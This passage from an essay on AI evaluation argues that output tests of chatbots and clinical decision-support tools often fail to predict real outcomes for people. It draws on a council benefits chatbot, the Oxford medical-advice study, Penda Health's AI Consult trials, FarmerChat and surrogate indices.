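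| Accuracy held up, but few residents used the chatbot | They didn't notice it or didn't trust it | Change how the council offers it |
| Residents got correct answers but didn't apply | The obstacle is elsewhere, perhaps in the form | Simplify the form |
| Most eligible people in both groups applied | The old web page was already good enough | Offer the chatbot only where the page fails, or drop it |
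| The interval runs from a two-point fall to an eight-point rise | The trial was too small | Collect more data before deciding |

The evaluators can use the table only if they planned for it. They need to grade a sample of answers from the trial by the testers' criteria, and to record who used the chatbot and who applied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends listing the likely ways to fail before collecting data, along with the evidence that would reveal each one. Otherwise the chatbot's supporters and critics will disagree about whether the chatbot or the form is to blame, and there will be no evidence to settle it.

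An AI tool can perform well and be used well without producing the intended benefit. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* gives the example of a tool that helps midwives identify high-risk pregnancies. The model can be accurate and the midwives can refer the right women, but the women will be no safer if they have no transport or the hospital has no room. IDinsight therefore wants a process evaluation, which checks whether everyone involved is doing what the plan requires, before anyone pays for an impact trial. That is good advice when a trial is expensive, but the delay could be wasteful for a cheap digital trial, where evaluators can study the process and the impact together.

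### Why test scores should not become the outcomes

Although the test score already exists and costs nothing more to collect, the evaluators can't use it to measure what difference the chatbot made, because the control group has no chatbot answers to mark. Developers have also spent months trying to raise the score, and may have succeeded in ways that don't help residents.

Lin and colleagues' warning about operational records also applies to the council's own data. A failure rate per answer understates the risk to a resident who asks four questions, and the logs contain nothing about residents who never opened the chatbot. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which starts with the claim somebody wants to make and then sets out the evidence that would support it. The contract covers the outcome, the number of opportunities for success or failure, the users and conditions,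 how the data were produced, and who controls access to them. Under such a contract, the council would need payment records to support the claim that "the chatbot helps eligible people to get their money".

Evaluators can reuse the testers' marking criteria more easily than the scores. Both groups in the briefing-note trial wrote notes, so the experts could apply the same criteria to all of them. Evaluators should set the criteria before they see any results, and the criteria must not favour features that only the AI tends to produce, such as neat headings.

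### What evaluators give back

After the trial, the evaluators can give the testers real questions for the test set, with personal details removed. They can also report how often people noticed errors, which shows how much protection human review provides. In the briefing-note example, writers caught 80 per cent of faulty summaries. The team could use that figure to set its next pass mark, and measure it again after improving the tool, because writers may read less carefully once they trust it.

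The evaluators can also help the testers weight different errors. Suppose 40% of eligible residents whom the chatbot wrongly turned away never claimed, compared with 8% of those who received a wrong phone number. The testers might then count a wrong refusal as five times as serious. They should treat this ratio as a rough guide, because the errors were not randomly assigned. Residents with complicated circumstances may get more wrong refusals and also be less likely to claim, regardless of what the chatbot tells them.

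Evaluators should wait until the trial ends to share most of this information with the developers. If they pass on every fault as they find it, the developers will fix the chatbot and the trial will no longer have a stable version to measure. Dangerous faults are the exception, and the plan should name someone who is not responsible for the trial's results to decide what counts as dangerous.

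## How well test results have predicted real effects

When the council's trial begins, nobody will know how well the chatbot's test scores predict its effects on residents. There is some guidance from other organisations, mostly in health care, where a few systems have been through both output tests and studies with real users. The tests predicted fairly well what a system would write, less well what people would do with it, and poorly whether anyone would end up better off.

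### The Oxford study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how three language models performed on their own and with users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

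For the output test, the researchers gave each model the full text of every scenario. They then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of the models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind.

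| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

After these conversations, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, whichever model they had used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, for example, about 47 per cent of the control group did. Chatbot users identified the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, about the same as the control group.

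On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when given the facts directly, but in only about 69 per cent when a participant had to supply them. Participants then included at most half of those correct suggestions in their final answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant supplied it later in only seven of those. The models also mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Some of the advice was inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

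The fall from 95 to 34 per cent probably exaggerates the problem. An answer earned full credit if it included one relevant condition, however many wrong ones it also listed. Participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The gap was much smaller for the level of care, which matters more to a patient's safety. The models scored 56 per cent on that measure on their own, so anyone who read the result would already have had doubts about releasing them. But no output test could have shown that people did just as well without a chatbot.

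Bean and colleagues also tried two common substitutes for a study with people. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. The models' scores on these were higher than the participants' scores in all 30 comparisons on naming conditions and 26 of 30 on the level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20.

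The second substitute used GPT-4o to play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, and their answers varied far less than people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Where simulated patients scored ten percentage points higher on choosing the level of care, real participants scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. OpenAI's deployment simulation was more accurate, but it replays real users' messages and forecasts only the model's replies.

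### Newer models and incomplete questions

The participants used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether the people using them will do better too. That depends partly on whether a model detects what a patient has left out.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap", the difference between a patient's first, incomplete message and the tidy case a model receives in a test. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

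Recent evidence suggests that models still tend not to ask for more information when they need it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations that reveal the patient's details a little at a time. After each message, the model had to choose among four actions, one of which was to ask for more information. When that was the right choice, the models asked in only 33.5 per cent of cases, even with a prompt designed to help. The prompt improved ten of the 11 models, but their average F1 across the four actions was still only 47 to 63 per cent. *CARE-Bench* is itself an output test, so it can't show how large the gap between test results and results with real users is now.

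The council could measure part of the gap at little cost by asking its chatbot each test question twice, once with all the relevant facts and once in the words of a resident's first email. If accuracy fell from 95 to 70 per cent, the developers would know to work on the chatbot's follow-up questions first.

### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult uses a language model to check the officer's notes during the visit and point out possible mistakes. Few similar tools have been through as many published evaluations.

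In the first version, launched in February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. Soon afterwards, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases. It could assess 99 of them and rated none of the advice as harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review by a panel of Kenyan doctors, covering 1,469 cases from July to September 2024. The panel found that 99 per cent of the answers fitted local guidelines, but 7.8 per cent contained potentially harmful advice.

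The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards, because if 7.8 per cent of answers were harmful, an audit of 99 cases would find none only about once in 3,000 attempts. The panel was probably stricter. It rated only 2.5 per cent of answers as major safety concerns, and many of those were debatable, often because the model had not objected to a mistake already in the officer's notes. At that rate, an audit of 99 cases would find no major concerns about 8 per cent of the time.

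Neither figure could predict what officers would do with the advice. Officers changed nothing in 62 per cent of the visits that the panel reviewed. The advice wholly or partly removed a risk in 118 of the 547 cases where the officer's first notes contained one. Harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases, which suggests that officers followed bad advice more readily than good. In some of the 67, though, the model may have missed an officer's mistake and the officer left it in place.

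In a later output test, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), five models answered 507 written cases from Kenyan nurses. GPT-4o, the model in AI Consult, was not among them. Doctors who didn't know the source of each answer rated the models above human clinicians on nine of 11 qualities. For fit with medical guidelines, the models averaged 4.25 to 4.72 out of 5 and the clinicians 2.86. The comparison may overstate the models' advantage, because the clinicians wrote by hand and more than half had under a year's experience. A reader of these scores could easily expect large benefits for patients.

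### From better notes to healthier patients

Penda redesigned AI Consult for January 2025. The second version runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and officers must acknowledge a red alert before they continue. Penda's staff tested and red-teamed it before release and found, for example, that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check too early and trap the officer in a series of pop-ups. They did not find that the tool would slow down when many officers used it at once. Penda's team discovered this only by watching officers at work, and engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

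Two studies of this version followed in quick succession. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes the first, which Penda and OpenAI ran and OpenAI funded. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the second, a randomised trial funded by the Gates Foundation.

| | Penda and OpenAI's study | Randomised trial |
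|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | January to April | April to July |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 officers | 9,347 patients analysed, 103 officers |
| Who had the tool | A random half of the officers in each clinic | A random half of all the officers |
| Extra support for using it | Coaching, feedback and recognition from March | None |
| Doctors' ratings of care | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
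| Patients | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% without the tool | Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2%, compared with 2.0% without the tool |

Neither difference in the last row is statistically significant. In both studies, officers with the tool wrote better diagnoses and plans, as the output tests had predicted, but there was no measurable change in patients' health.

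In the first study, the colour of the diagnosis signal also predicted diagnostic errors. Doctors who knew nothing about AI Consult found these errors in 46 per cent of visits that ended with a red signal, 35 per cent of those that ended with yellow and 21 per cent of those that ended with green. The signal for investigations, such as blood tests, had no such relationship with errors.

Roll-out support seems to have mattered a lot. In the first weeks, officers who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as officers whose alerts Penda had hidden. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached officers individually and showed them how their record compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with a red alert fell to 20 per cent, but stayed at 40 per cent in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4 to 13 per cent.

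Penda and OpenAI treat that rise as evidence for active support, but Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts in the first month, which weakens that evidence. Based on the published intervals, a difference of that size would also arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The trial is still consistent with their interpretation. Without the extra support, officers fully followed only 19.5 per cent of the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, although the experts considered 92 per cent of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

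### Why patients did no better

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures in the trial, which was not statistically significant. Slightly more patients had a treatment failure in the AI group than in the control group, 102 compared with 94. The 23 per cent comes from an odds ratio of 0.77, which adjusts for differences between clinics and officers. The adjustment is reasonable because one clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients but only 9 per cent of the control group's. The odds ratio's 95 per cent interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

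The main reason for this uncertainty is that about 98 per cent of patients in both groups recovered without a treatment failure. A tool can help only the other 2 per cent, and some of them would have stayed ill whatever the officer did. If half of all failures came from errors that AI Consult could prevent, and it prevented 16 per cent of those errors, failures would fall from 2 per cent of patients to 1.84 per cent. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 115,000 patients in each group to detect that fall, even before allowing for the grouping of patients by officer. The actual trial was designed to detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told the reporter that about 139,000 people would be needed to find a meaningful difference.

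Other factors may also have contributed. Doctors rated care from the notes, and in the first study officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. In the trial, there was no clear difference in how well officers prescribed antibiotics or diagnosed high blood pressure, though some of those comparisons involved few patients. Control officers may also have learned from colleagues with AI Consult, or from using the earlier version themselves.

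Clinicians in the trial made better decisions with AI Consult, and NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reasonably puts this in its headline. The tool cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. But a health ministry has no good evidence yet that the tool will reduce the number of sick people.

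### FarmerChat at four levels

Digital Green, a non-profit, advises farmers on crops and livestock through an AI service called FarmerChat. About 1.6 million farmers in six countries have used it. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, reviews the evidence at each of the Playbook's levels.

| Level | Evidence | Main weakness |
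|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | On one test of crop advice, extra training raised average recall from 0.26 to above 0.5 | Some crops improved much less than others |
| 2. Product | Shorter registration raised completed sign-ups by 21 per cent, and free mobile data went with 31 per cent more queries | More use doesn't show that the advice is good |
| 3. User | About seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had acted on the advice | Farmers reported this themselves, and there was no comparison group |
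| 4. Impact | Randomised trials are under way with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux | The post gives no results |

FarmerChat therefore has evidence at the first three levels, but there is no evidence yet that it raises harvests or incomes. The survey is a weak measure, but Digital Green sensibly used its result to justify paying for the trials.

The levels also affect each other. If seven in ten farmers act on what they read, both good advice and wrong pesticide doses will spread quickly. A recall of just over half is also more worrying when uptake is high, because farmers may act on advice that leaves out something important. Digital Green is right to keep adding crops, languages and high-stakes topics to its tests while the trials run.

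### Predicting late outcomes from early measures

Harvests take a season and school results can take years, and by then the team will have replaced the system. Economists sometimes use a surrogate index, which combines several early measures into a prediction of the final outcome. Evaluators build it in three steps. They first take past records that contain both the early measures and the final outcome, and calculate the average outcome for each combination of early measures. In a new trial, they record only the early measures and give each person the matching average. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' averages:

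estimated effect = average predicted outcome with the system − average predicted outcome without it.

In an invented example, the council knows from past records how often residents received help with rent, depending on how far they had got after a week.

| Progress after a week | Received help, in past records | Control group | Chatbot group | New version's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not started the form | 5% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
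| Had started it | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Had sent it with proof of income | 80% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Predicted share who receive help | | **27.5%** | **35%** | **50%** |

The index predicts that the chatbot will raise the share of people who receive help by 7.5 percentage points, and the council gets this estimate in a week instead of three months.

This works only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the system affects the final outcome only through the early measures. If the chatbot also warns residents to report a change of income, and this prevents a later refusal, the index will not capture that benefit. The second is that the early measures predict the final outcome as well in the new trial as they did in the past records.

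A change to the system can easily break the second assumption. Suppose the new version fills in the form for residents, so half of them send it within a week. The index predicts a gain of 22.5 points. But sending the form used to be a sign that a resident understood the rules and had a sound claim, and now it may only show that they pressed a button. If the council accepts 50 per cent of these forms instead of 80, the share of residents who receive help is 35 per cent. The real gain is still 7.5 points, a third of what the index predicted.

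Some of Penda's measures could mislead in similar ways. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9 per cent compared with 12.3), perhaps because they were satisfied to have been given something. An index that counted "did not go to another clinic" as a good sign could therefore favour needless prescriptions. Automated ratings are also risky. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13 per cent when doctors rated the visits and 22 per cent when GPT-4.1 did. Penda and OpenAI suggest that officers may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model.

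In principle, Penda could use the trial's data to build an index for its next version by checking whether better-rated visits led to fewer treatment failures. But experts rated only 2,000 visits. If about 2 per cent of those patients had a treatment failure, there would be only about 40 failures, too few to support an index with several measures.

An organisation that uses an index should keep tracking some people through to the final outcome, and should repeat this check after any change that affects how people produce the early measures. Correcting the chatbot's facts would probably leave the council's index usable, but adding help with the form probably would not.

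### Should evaluation centre on people or outputs?

Results like these have strengthened the argument that evaluators should judge AI by its effects on people. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) analyse 28 cases from education, health care, software and law in which good test scores did not lead to usefulness in practice. They blame three habits: measuring what is convenient instead of what matters, testing people only while they have the AI's help, and reporting averages that hide failures for some groups. For instance, a student may finish more exercises with a chatbot but remember less of the material a month later.

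They propose measuring a system's utility to each kind of user:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before.

"Before" can mean either the user's starting level or what the user could do at the same point without help. Most students improve over a term, so without a control group, a comparison with their starting level would include gains from ordinary teaching in the AI's measured effect.

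The 28 cases show that the problem occurs in many fields, but because they are all failures, they can't show how often test results mislead. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users to make their approach practical, but this remedy is open to the same criticism, since simulated patients were one of the substitutes that failed in the Oxford study.

Sumant Ranji, a doctor who works on diagnosis, also argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test for AI tools is how they perform when real patients need to know where to go for care. He advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage until the chatbots have been tested this way.

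Many engineers think quick tests of a model's outputs, or "evals", are often enough. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI: "evals are surprisingly often all you need." The Agency Fund, which supports non-profits that build AI tools, considers both evals and economists' trials valuable but neither sufficient. A reader commented below the post that each level of evaluation is far harder and more expensive than the one before.

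Low cost is a good argument for output tests, though people sometimes overstate it. Mwaniki and colleagues paid less than $9 per model for answers to all 507 cases, but they then needed six experienced doctors, who spent most of August 2025 marking the answers. Skipping the expert marking would save most of the money, but there would be much less reason to believe the scores.

The strongest argument for output tests is that they can prevent harm, since nobody should find out whether a tool's advice is dangerous by trying it on patients. A trial is also a poor way to detect rare harm. Penda's trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions. Reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The doctors who read 1,469 of the first version's answers found 115 pieces of potentially harmful advice. They could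 describe each one to the developers, who could not have learned these details from a comparison of death rates.

A good test score can justify letting people try an AI system, but showing that the system helps them requires measuring outcomes. Amsterdam's welfare model did well in tests on past applications but failed in its pilot.

The two sides also tend to overlook studies between an output test and a full trial. Without treating any patients, the Oxford researchers found a problem that tests with exam questions and simulated patients had not revealed. They paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, although the doctors' time and the software cost more. The council could similarly give a few hundred residents a description of an invented household and ask them to use either the chatbot or the old web page to find out whether that household should claim.
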